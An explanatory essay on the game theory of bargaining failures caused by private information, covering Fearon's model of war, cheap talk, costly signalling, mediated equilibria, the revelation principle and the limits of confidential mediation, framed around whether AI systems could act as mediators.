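# Could AI mediators resolve bargaining failures caused by private information?

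## Why do rational parties fail to reach a deal that both would prefer?

Bargaining fails when two parties end up in a war, lawsuit or strike even though there was a settlement both would have preferred. Economists and political scientists trace many such failures to private information. Each party knows things about itself that the other doesn't, such as its strength or how much it would lose in a fight, and each can gain by misrepresenting them. Mediation theory studies when a third party can help. It is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. In this literature, a mediator hears both sides in confidence and recommends a settlement that either side may refuse. An AI mediator would be a software system, such as a large language model, in that role. The parties might be companies in a commercial dispute, states close to war,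 or AI systems bargaining for their owners. How a mediator can help them depends on why the bargaining failed.

The standard account of why rational states go to war comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are costly, yet they recur. Fearon argued that whatever division of territory or influence a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing, whereas many scholars had thought it enough to show that each side expected to gain more from war than it lost.

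In his example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so neither should accept less than $30, and both are better off with any split that gives each more than that.

### The bargaining range

The same reasoning works for any prize that the parties can divide. Let the prize be worth 1. In a settlement, party A receives a share *x* and party B receives 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. Fighting costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, each measured as a fraction of what the prize is worth to that party. A party that cares little about the prize therefore has a high cost, even if it expects few losses in battle.

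War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so B prefers any settlement in which its share, 1 − *x*, is larger than that, meaning *x* is smaller than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range, the set of settlements that both parties prefer to conflict, runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists as long as fighting has any cost.

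Fearon's derivation assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither party prefers an even chance of getting everything or nothing to getting half for certain, and that the prize is divisible.

If the last assumption fails, the range may contain no feasible deal. Fearon accepts that indivisible issues could cause war, but finds this explanation less compelling than his other two. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for example, but states can usually offer money, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. When they do not, he suspects the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the issue itself.

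Fearon takes commitment problems more seriously. In these cases, both parties can see a deal they prefer to war, but one of them would have reason to break it later. A declining state may attack a rising neighbour because the neighbour cannot commit to keeping its demands modest once it has grown strong. A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect, as does a dispute over territory that would shift the military balance. These problems can arise even when both parties are fully informed, so better information alone would not prevent war.

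The remaining cause is private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it, which is where a mediator who handles confidential information could most obviously help. Fearon's historical cases make it plausible that both this problem and commitment problems have caused real wars, but they don't show how often each is the cause.

### A worked example

Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that fighting would cost A 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. B is either "tough", with a cost of fighting of 0.05, or "soft", with a cost of 0.3, and only B knows which. In game theory, a party's *type* is what it privately knows about itself that matters to the bargain, so B has two possible types. A's *prior belief* is the probability A assigns to each type before either party says or does anything. The usual models assume that both parties know this prior.

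A tough B can expect 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from war, and a soft B only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The bargaining range therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.65 if B is tough and from 0.5 to 0.9 if B is soft. A demands a share for itself, and B either accepts or fights. We assume B accepts a demand that leaves it exactly as well off as war would.

| A's demand | Left for B | Tough B | Soft B | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
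| 0.65 | 0.35 | accepts | accepts | 0.65 for certain |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | fights | accepts | 0.90 if B is soft, 0.50 if B is tough |

A's only sensible demands are 0.65 and 0.9. A demand below 0.65 gives away more than A needs to, one between the two makes the tough B fight while taking less than the soft B would concede, and one above 0.9 makes war certain. If *q* is the probability that B is soft, demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), or 0.5 + 0.4*q*. That exceeds 0.65 when *q* is above 0.375. So when A thinks B is more than 37.5% likely to be soft, it demands 0.9, and war follows if B is tough.

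Suppose A thinks the two types of B are equally likely. The high demand then brings A 0.7 on average, compared with a certain 0.65 from the lower demand, but it carries a 50% chance of a war that would destroy 0.15 of the prize. A knows that both types would accept the lower demand, yet taking the risk is rational because it brings A more on average. This trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of war is the core of Fearon's model, which allows B's cost of war to take any value within a range.

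The more war would cost A, the less risk it will run. In the two-type case, A makes the high demand only when *q*, the probability it assigns to B being soft, exceeds (*c*<sub>A</sub> + B's tough cost) ÷ (*c*<sub>A</sub> + B's soft cost). If war cost A 0.3 instead of 0.1, that threshold would be 58%.

These strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that each party does as well as it can given its beliefs and what the other party does. A tough B fights because it expects 0.35 from fighting and would get only 0.1 by accepting. A soft B accepts because it would get no more by fighting. A makes the demand that gives it the most on average, given those responses.

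If A could lower its demand to 0.65 after a refusal, as real negotiators do when they haggle, a soft B that expected the milder demand would refuse the first one too. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) proves a more general result. In a wide class of negotiations where one side has private information, every equilibrium has the same risk of war and the same division of benefits as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. If two types of B both settle, they must settle on the same terms, since otherwise the type with the worse terms would copy the other. The result does not cover procedures that involve chance beyond the initial draw of B's type or that change the value of war through the bargaining itself. The paper also finds no significant link between ultimatums and war in data on international crises.

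### Why B cannot simply say that it is tough

A tough B can't avoid war by telling A that it is tough, because a soft B would make the same claim. If A believed the claim, it would demand 0.65 instead of 0.9, and there would be no war. But a soft B could then keep 0.35 instead of 0.1 by passing for tough, and it faces no penalty for lying. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and continues to demand 0.9.

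Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. The sender gives up nothing by sending them, and the listener cannot check them. Fearon proved that, in his model, if A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the overall risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. An announcement may shift A's beliefs, but not enough to change its demand.

Cheap talk can convey information in some settings. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision affecting both. In their equilibria the sender reveals only the interval in which the truth lies, and even that requires some overlap of interests. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, notes that every such game has a "babbling" equilibrium in which the messages carry no information, and that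 in some games this is the only kind, for instance when the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the truth. B's position is close to this, because a soft B always wants the lower demand and a tough B never loses by it.

Fearon's historical example is the crisis of July 1914. German leaders received direct and indirect warnings from St. Petersburg that Russia would fight if Austria moved to crush Serbia. They discounted the warnings because Russia would have had reason to issue them whether or not it intended to fight. "There is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg," the German secretary of state wrote to his ambassador in London. The German chancellor was hiding how firmly Berlin supported Austria, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do. Britain gave a stronger warning only on 29 July, when backing down had become difficult.

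Any proposed remedy has to meet two conditions. *Incentive compatibility* requires that no party gain by misreporting its type. The arrangement "A takes 0.65 if B reports that it is tough and 0.9 if B reports that it is soft" fails because a soft B gains 0.25 by lying. The *participation constraint* requires that each party do at least as well by accepting a settlement as by fighting or walking away. Here that means at least 0.5 for A, 0.35 for a tough B and 0.1 for a soft B. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, apply the participation constraint strictly because no court stands above states. In their analysis, a state may still choose war after seeing the proposed terms and working out what they imply about its opponent.

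A flat settlement of 0.65 passes both tests. B has no reason to lie because its report does not affect the terms, and every type does at least as well as it would in war. But A will not propose this settlement as long as demanding 0.9 gives A more on average.

### Secrets about cost and secrets about strength

B's cost of fighting is a *private value*, meaning that it affects only B's payoff. War is worth 0.5 to A whether B is tough or soft. Private information about military strength has *interdependent value*, meaning that it affects both sides' payoffs. If B has a better army than A supposes, A's chance of winning is lower than A supposes. Fey and Ramsay found that uncertainty about strength makes it much harder to guarantee peace than uncertainty about cost does.

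Private information about strength can also hide the bargaining range. If both people in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Fearon points out that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must come from something one of them knows and the other does not. In principle, they could pool what they know and find that a deal was available.

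In practice, disclosing private information can fail to persuade the other side and can hurt the party that discloses it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew far more about the quality of its own recently reformed army, but it had no way to convey this. The Russians would not have believed general claims about Japanese fighting power, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A party in Japan's position needs someone who will believe its secret and keep it from the enemy.

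Fearon is cautious about how much private information about strength explains. If it were often decisive, leaders facing an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no crisis in which leaders clearly reasoned this way, although they very often revise their view of an opponent's *willingness* to fight. Some disagreements about strength may instead come from errors of judgement in a complicated world.

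### Why costly signals only partly help

If talk fails because B risks nothing by talking, B might do something that requires sacrifice or risk. States, for example, build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances, station forces abroad, or make public threats that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. Such an action is informative only if a soft B would be unwilling to copy it.

The worked example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that B could publicly waste some of its resources before A makes its demand. A soft B gains 0.25 from looking tough, so a tough B would have to waste at least that much to set itself apart. But a tough B would not waste even a small amount, because it ends up with 0.35 whether it convinces A and settles or fails to convince A and fights.

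A useful signal would have to hurt a soft B far more than a tough one, and running a risk of war does that. Compared with a settlement at 0.65, which gives B 0.35, war leaves a soft B 0.25 worse off and a tough B no worse off. But a soft B that expects to keep only 0.1 once A knows its type would get just as much from war, so no risk short of certain war will stop it from bluffing. A smaller risk is enough if a soft B gets more for admitting its type. If it got 0.3, a one-in-five chance of war would be just enough, because bluffing would then yield 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

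Fearon concluded that costly signals do not remove the risk of war and may increase it, because the actions that best convey resolve are those that make war more likely. His later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), compares two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying for a mobilisation, or tie hands, by making a public commitment that would be politically painful to abandon. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

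Researchers disagree about whether leaders behave this way. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues, mainly from Cold War crises, that states avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. If he is right, governments seldom send one of the theory's stronger signals. Laboratory experiments give more support to signalling in general. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested sunk costs, tied hands and two newer variants, and found that each could make a threat more credible when the costs were high.

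### Lawsuits and strikes

The argument also applies to parties other than states. If war is replaced with a trial, the worked example becomes essentially the model in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984). In that model, as described in *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014), a defendant privately knows how likely a court is to find him liable, and the plaintiff demands a sum to settle. Defendants with weak cases pay, while those with strong cases refuse and go to trial, and both sides then bear legal costs that a settlement would have saved.

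Letting the informed party make the proposal does not help much. Daughety and Reinganum also describe a 1986 model by Reinganum and Wilde in which the plaintiff knows her damages and the defendant does not. Plaintiffs with different damages demand different sums, so the defendant can infer the damages exactly from the demand. But he must still reject high demands more often than low ones, because otherwise plaintiffs with small losses would inflate their demands. Some cases therefore go to trial even though the demand has already revealed the damages.

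Parties to a war or a lawsuit know that some settlement would be better than fighting. In a sale, by contrast, the two sides may not know whether any trade is worthwhile, because the buyer may value the good less than the seller does. Under this uncertainty, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy.

In wage bargaining, the private information is usually how much the firm can afford to pay. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) report in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that strikes occurred in 10 to 20 percent of contract negotiations in older data. In their account, a profitable firm settles early at a high wage, while a firm that can pay little sits through a strike to prove it. They cite a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and the United Auto Workers, in which a union leader says the company might persuade him its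 offer was final "after a month, but not after five days".

Strike data partly support this account. Strikes in the United States were more frequent and longer where a firm's share price was more volatile, as the theory predicts if volatility reflects the union's uncertainty about what the firm can pay. The theory also implies that wages should fall as a strike continues. One study found a drop of 3 percent per 100 days, but another found no significant relationship.

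## How can a mediator with no power and no information of its own prevent a conflict?

Strikes and wars can reveal private information, but both sides can lose a lot in the process. A mediator offers another way to reveal it. In the theory, the mediator has no money to offer, can't threaten force, and at the start knows no more about either party than the other party does. But it controls how much each side learns about the other.

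### Private recommendations

A mediator can help by controlling information even when neither party has a secret. The economist Roger Myerson shows this in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* with a small game based on one by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The original does not name the actions, but they fit a dispute in which each party either yields or stands firm. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

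| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both parties prefer the outcome 4, 4 to a clash, but it is not stable, because either could get 5 by standing firm. Without help, three outcomes are stable: A gives way, B gives way, or each chooses at random with equal odds. In the random case, they clash a quarter of the time and each averages 2.5. If they instead toss a coin in public to decide who gives way, each averages 3, and neither gains by ignoring the coin.

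With a mediator they can average 3.33. The mediator picks one of the three cells other than the clash, with equal odds, and tells each party only its own action. A party that hears "stand firm" can infer that the other will yield, so it obeys. A party that hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. It has no reason to disobey, because yielding (the average of 4 and 1) and standing firm (the average of 5 and 0) both bring it 2.5 on average. If it knew that the other party would yield too, it would stand firm, and the parties could not reach the 4, 4 outcome.

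Aumann introduced this idea, known as *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the possible combinations of actions. A mediator uses these probabilities to draw one combination and privately tells each party its part, and each party does best by obeying as long as the others obey. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, point out that Aumann's original definition did not need a mediator, since any suitably linked private signals would work.

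The concept assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs and the probabilities behind the draw, and that each expects the other to obey. Nobody has to make a binding promise, although more outcomes become possible if the parties let the mediator act for them. People in experiments often follow such advice. Forges and Ray cite a study by Duffy and Feltovich of a game much like this one, in which participants followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not.

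### Confidential reports

When the parties have secrets, the mediator has to ask for them. In the 1980s Myerson and Françoise Forges extended Aumann's idea to this case. Each party first reports its type to the mediator in private, and the mediator then makes private recommendations that depend on the reports. The result is a *communication equilibrium*, or mediated equilibrium, if no party can gain by lying about its type, disobeying its recommendation, or doing both.

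A mediator that looks reasonable can easily fail this test. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer, and each thinks the other equally likely to have either value. Suppose the mediator recommends a sale whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, at a price halfway between the two reported values. If a seller with a value of $0 reports it truthfully, he sells at $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he sells at $90 half the time and not at all otherwise, for an average of $45, so he does better by lying.

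Myerson's remedy lets some good deals fail. When both parties are eager to trade (the seller values the item at $0 and the buyer at $100), the mediator recommends a price of $50. When only one is eager, the mediator recommends a sale with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant party just willing to trade, so one in six of these sales never happens. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether he tells the truth or lies, so he gains nothing by lying.

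The plan also depends on the buyer and seller reporting separately. If the seller heard the buyer admit to being eager before making his own report, he could expect $66.67 by lying but only $50 by being honest.

A communication equilibrium thus needs more than a correlated equilibrium does. The mediator must choose a rule in advance, the parties must know the rule and believe that the mediator will follow it, and the mediator must keep each side's report secret from the other.

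### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* states that if rational parties can reach an outcome in equilibrium under any institution, they can also reach it through a mediator who receives truthful reports and makes recommendations that everyone follows. Researchers can therefore look for the best way to arrange a negotiation by considering only mediators of this kind, instead of examining endless arrangements one by one.

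Myerson's proof starts with an existing procedure in which, say, a weak party's best strategy is to bluff half the time and refuse certain offers. The mediator asks the party for its true type, simulates the procedure, bluffing as often as the party would have, and recommends the action the party would have ended up taking. If the party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, so that strategy would not have been its best.

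A theorist can therefore find the lowest risk of war that any form of talks can achieve by studying only truthful mediators. The limits on these mediators can be written as inequalities, which are often easy to solve. It also follows that direct talks can never do better than the best possible mediator, though they may do as well.

The principle has exceptions. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) cites work showing that results of this kind can fail when parties hold evidence that others can check, when several designers each set their own rules, when the designer cannot commit to a rule, or when computing power is limited. The paper also studies games with several stages. If parties in these games must act rationally even after someone has made a mistake, reports and recommendations alone are not always enough. The mediator may also need to send a message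 promising to disregard what a party tells it later. With that message, the achievable outcomes are the same ones that Myerson's simpler method identifies.

### Two rivals of unknown strength

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) applied these tools to war. In their model, two parties contest a prize worth 1, and war shrinks it to a fraction *θ*. Each party is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and only that party knows which. If two equally strong parties fight, each expects half of what is left. If a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party expects a larger share *p* of what is left, which is worth more than half of the undamaged prize.

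The mediator favours neither side and wants only to make war as unlikely as possible. It commits in advance to a rule that turns the two sides' reports into a recommendation. War follows if either side refuses the recommendation or if the mediator leaves without making one.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a version in which war shrinks the prize to 70% of its value, a strong party takes all that remains when it fights a weak one, and each party is strong with probability 1/2. The paper gives the mediator's best rule for this case and the resulting probability of peace. The other figures below are calculated from the model of Hörner and colleagues.

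| War payoff | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strong party | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Weak party | 0 | 0.35 |

A strong party that knows nothing about its rival expects 0.525 from war, the average of 0.35 and 0.7. A weak party expects 0.175. No fixed split can satisfy two strong parties, because together they would want 1.05, which is more than the whole. Without any exchange of information, the best the two sides can do is a 70/30 split whatever their types. The favoured side always accepts and the other side accepts only if it is weak, so peace has a probability of one half.

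In the earlier example, B's cost of fighting was secret, and every type would accept a settlement at 0.65. Here strength is secret, and no single settlement is acceptable to every type, so some information has to pass between the parties.

But no exchange of information can guarantee peace in this case. If every pair of reports led to a peaceful split, a weak party could collect a strong party's share by claiming to be strong. Each side would then report honestly only if it expected the same share whether it was strong or weak. The two sides' shares add up to 1, so at least one side would expect no more than 0.5, and if that side were strong it would rather fight for 0.525. The scheme therefore has to keep some risk of war, placed where it hurts a weak party that pretends to be strong.

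### The mediator's rule

The rule that makes peace most likely is as follows.

| Reports | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50/50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70/30 in favour of the strong party with probability 5/8, otherwise 50/50 |
| Both strong | 50/50 with probability 1/2, otherwise the mediator walks out |

If both parties are honest and accept the mediator's recommendations, war occurs only when both are strong and the mediator walks out. Both are strong a quarter of the time, so the probability of war is 0.125 and the probability of peace is 0.875.

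A weak party has to be willing to admit its weakness. If it does, it gets 0.5 against a weak rival. Against a strong rival, it gets 0.3 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, which averages 0.375. The two kinds of rival are equally likely, so honesty gives it 0.4375 on average. If the weak party claims to be strong, it averages 0.625 against a weak rival. Against a strong rival, it gets 0.5 half the time and fights a war that leaves it with nothing the other half, which averages 0.25. Lying therefore also gives it 0.4375 on average, so it gains nothing by lying.

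A strong party must be willing to accept both of the mediator's possible offers. If the mediator offers it 0.7, it can infer that its rival is weak, but war against a weak rival would also bring it 0.7, so it has no reason to refuse. It would refuse 50/50 if it were sure that its rival was weak, but the mediator also makes that offer when both parties are strong. The chance of facing a weak rival and being offered 50/50 is 1/2 × 3/8, or 3/16, and the chance of facing a strong rival and being offered 50/50 is 1/2 × 1/2, or 4/16. A strong party offered 50/50 therefore puts the probability of a weak rival at 3/7. Fighting would bring it an expected 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as settling, so it is just willing to settle.

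A strong party might also pose as weak, hoping that a 50/50 recommendation will expose a weak rival it can then attack. After lying, it does best to fight no matter what the mediator recommends. That gives it 0.525, the same as it would get from honesty or from war without mediation. A weak party always prefers to accept the recommendation, because even 0.3 is better than the zero it would get from fighting a strong rival.

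### Why direct talks do worse

If the parties instead announce their types to each other, or the mediator passes on everything it hears, a strong party will know when its rival is weak. It will then refuse anything less than 0.7, so the mediator can no longer recommend 50/50 to a mixed pair. A weak party that admits it is weak now expects only 0.4 (0.5 against a weak rival and 0.3 against a strong one). If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 against a weak rival and, against a strong one, whatever two supposedly strong parties can expect.

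In the model's best truthful equilibrium of direct talks, two parties that both claim to be strong can now settle only one time in five and must otherwise fight, to deter weak parties from claiming to be strong. This makes the risk of war 20% instead of 12.5%.

Two inequalities show where the difference comes from. Let *m* be the probability that a mixed pair hears "50/50", and let *s* be the probability that two strong parties do. A weak party is honest as long as

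*s* ≤ 0.2 + 0.8*m*.

A larger *m* makes admitting weakness more attractive and pretending to be strong less so, which leaves room for more settlements between strong parties. But *m* cannot rise freely. By rejecting 50/50, a strong party gains 0.2 if its rival is weak and loses 0.15 if its rival is strong. It accepts only as long as

*m* ≤ 0.75*s*.

In direct talks *m* is zero, so *s* cannot exceed 0.2. A mediator can raise both together until *s* reaches 0.5 and *m* reaches 0.375, the probabilities in the rule above.

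Casella and colleagues call this technique *obfuscation* and credit the idea to Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook. The mediator never lies under this rule, but it gives the same recommendation in two different situations, so a strong party cannot tell which one it is in.

Obfuscation helps weak parties and slightly hurts strong ones. In the example, moving from direct talks to mediation raises a weak party's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.4375 and lowers a strong party's from 0.54 to 0.525. Hörner and colleagues compare the two arrangements by their average results before either party knows its type, and by that measure the mediator is better. But a party that already knows it is strong has a reason to hold out for direct talks.

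The scheme requires the mediator to meet each side alone, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the early 1970s and Jimmy Carter did at Camp David. It cannot work under open procedures such as those Hörner and colleagues cite at the World Trade Organization, whose rules for settling disputes require all communications to be open to the disputants.

Direct talks can be more complicated than one exchange of truthful announcements. Parties might sometimes bluff, but Hörner and colleagues proved that, in their model, no equilibrium with bluffing in a single round of talks makes peace as likely as the best mediator does. They did not determine what longer talks could achieve. In simulations, they found no benefit from a second round with two possible messages, but they note that in some games talks with no fixed end achieve more than any finite number of rounds.

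Their version of direct talks helps the parties by giving them a public lottery, which decides whether two strong parties settle or fight. Hörner and colleagues argue that the parties could run such a lottery themselves with another round of messages. Casella and colleagues doubt that real participants could manage this. If they couldn't, direct talks would do worse than 0.8.

### When obfuscation helps

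When the prize shrinks to 0.7, the mediator beats direct talks only if the probability that a party is strong lies between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, a strong party is so likely to face another strong one that it will accept an equal split without help. Below it, a strong party that heard "50/50" would think its rival too likely to be weak, so the mediator cannot hide weak parties among strong ones.

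Casella and colleagues also work out the case in which each party is strong with probability 1/3. When one party is strong and the other weak, the best mediator proposes a 70/30 split three-quarters of the time and walks out otherwise. When both are strong, it always walks out. The overall probability of peace is 0.778, which the parties could also achieve by talking directly.

Mediation helps in a wider range of cases when war is more destructive. If a strong party wins outright and war would destroy more than a third of the prize, the mediator does better than direct talks unless an equal split would already satisfy everyone. In that case, a strong party might also pose as weak to learn whether its rival is weak, and attack if it is. To prevent this, the mediator sometimes recommends an unequal split to two weak parties, so that neither can tell from the terms whether its rival is weak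 or strong.

Even inside the favourable range, the best rule relies on several exact ties. A weak party does equally well by lying or being honest, and a strong party that hears "50/50" does equally well by fighting or settling. If one weak party in ten lied, that strong party would expect 0.503 from fighting and should refuse the split. Casella and colleagues stress this fragility, and in their experiment the mediator did not make peace more frequent.

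The mediator can break the ties by accepting a slightly lower probability of peace. Suppose it offered a mixed pair 71/29 with probability 0.71 and 50/50 otherwise, and settled disputes between two strong parties 40% of the time. Honesty and acceptance would then be strictly better for both types, and the probability of peace would fall only to 0.85. But the margins would still be small, with a weak party gaining only about 0.001 by being honest.

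### Why power to enforce adds nothing here

Unlike a mediator, an arbitrator makes decisions that the parties must accept once they have agreed to take part. Hörner and colleagues proved that in their model the best mediator achieves the same probability of peace as the best arbitrator, even though an arbitrator can impose terms that a party would reject if it were free to do so.

In the example, the best arbitrator would always give a mixed pair 62.5/37.5. The strong party can infer from those terms that its rival is weak and would rather fight for 0.7, but it has given up the right to refuse. It would refuse the same terms from a mediator, so the mediator instead offers 70/30 with probability 5/8 and 50/50 with probability 3/8. The strong party's average share is still 0.625. It accepts 0.7 because a war would bring it no more, and it accepts 0.5 because it does not know that its rival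 is weak. Both types expect the same payoffs as under arbitration, and two strong parties settle half the time in either case.

Hörner and colleagues prove that managing information can fully replace enforcement in a model with two evenly matched sides and two types. They present this as settling a long dispute in international relations over whether institutions can keep the peace without the backing of state power, but that claim goes further than the proof. As they acknowledge, the best schemes in most other bargaining problems need someone who can hold the parties to terms.

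The mediator and the arbitrator must also be able to walk out. When both parties report that they are strong, the mediator must abandon the talks half the time, even though each party would accept a 50/50 split. If the parties doubt that it will, mediation can lose its advantage over direct talks. An arbitrator that could not refuse to settle a case would impose a peaceful split every time, so weak parties would all claim to be strong, and a strong party could not count on more than half the prize. A strong party would never agree to such arbitration, because it expects 0.525 from war.

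## Which bargaining failures survive even the best mediator?

For the two rivals of unknown strength, even the best mediator can cut the risk of war only from 20% to 12.5%. In other disputes, a confidential mediator achieves no more than the parties could by talking directly. Whether a mediator helps depends mostly on what the private information is about.

### Buyers and sellers

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller and one possible buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to them and has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. They proved that no procedure, with or without a mediator, can meet all of these conditions at once:

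- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then
- neither side gains by misreporting its value
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider contributes money.

The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each could lie anywhere within a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap. If the buyer's range lay entirely above the seller's, a fixed price between them would solve the problem. The theorem also assumes that a party's payoff is the value of the object plus or minus the money that changes hands. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this last assumption and find that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible.

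The proof rests on how much profit people must receive to report their values truthfully. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who claims a slightly lower value than the true one trades on the same terms as a buyer who really has that lower value, but gains slightly more from each trade. An honest buyer must therefore expect more profit than a buyer with a slightly lower value, by an amount that depends on how often the lower-value buyer trades. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*. Adding up these differences in profit from 0 to *v* gives an expected profit of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers.

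By the same reasoning, sellers must gain at least 1/6 on average, so the two sides together must gain at least 1/3 to report honestly. But the trades create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

Without a subsidy from an outsider, some worthwhile trades must fail. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the object is sold only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least *k*. The trades then create an average gain of (1 − *k*)²(1 + 2*k*)/6, and the two sides together must receive an average of (1 − *k*)³/3 to report their values honestly. The gain is large enough once *k* reaches 1/4, when both amounts equal 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule produces a larger average gain without a subsidy. At *k* = 1/4, the rule blocks 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of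 the possible gains, because the blocked trades are the least valuable.

A mediator could apply this rule to confidential reports, but the parties don't need one. They can each write down a bid and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium of this game, a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* bids 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so they trade exactly when *v* is at least 1/4 above *c*. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62 and a seller with a value of 0.6 bids 0.65, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

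| Procedure | When they trade | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule, or midpoint bidding | buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | buyer's value is above 0.5 and seller's is below | 1/8 | 75% |

The bidding game also has worse equilibria, so a mediator might help the parties find a good one. Midpoint bidding may also not be the best procedure when values are distributed differently. But simple procedures leave limited room for improvement. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

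### Secret costs of war

Fey and Ramsay show that some procedure can always keep the peace if the only secrets are about the cost of fighting. Each side receives a share equal to its known chance of winning. In the first worked example, where B was either tough or soft, A would take 0.6 and B 0.4, and both types of B would prefer this to war.

A procedure that always keeps the peace has to give B the same terms whether it is soft or tough, since otherwise a soft B would pose as tough. A state can therefore benefit from its resolve only where war is possible. A would also rather demand 0.9 and risk war than accept a safe 0.6, because the demand brings it 0.7 on average when the two types of B are equally likely.

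Suppose A keeps the right to make the demand, and a mediator first speaks to B in confidence. The mediator wants A to lower its demand to 0.65 when B is tough. But a soft B will admit to being soft only if that makes the lower demand at least as likely as pretending to be tough would. So the mediator must recommend 0.65 at least as often when B is soft as when B is tough. The recommendation is therefore no evidence that B is tough, and A still demands 0.9. Obfuscation does not help either, because the same argument applies however the mediator mixes its recommendations.

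When each side's only secret is its own cost of war, the parties can reach any outcome through direct talks that they could reach through a mediator. Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved this for a wide class of negotiations in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*. This is true however biased the mediator is and however many private meetings it holds. The proof assumes that the mediator knows only what the parties tell it, cannot check their claims, cannot change the rules of the bargaining, and cannot stop either side from rejecting a settlement.

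The proof replaces the mediator with an open conversation. Each side announces its cost of war and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as either side picks its number at random, so neither side can rig it alone. They then use the result to select the settlement the mediator would have recommended. Revealing the costs does no harm, because learning that B has a high cost of war does not change what A would get by fighting.

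When the parties' secrets are about their strength, revealing them does harm, because a strong party that learns its rival is weak refuses an equal split. This is why Hörner and colleagues found that confidential mediation has an advantage and Fey and Ramsay did not.

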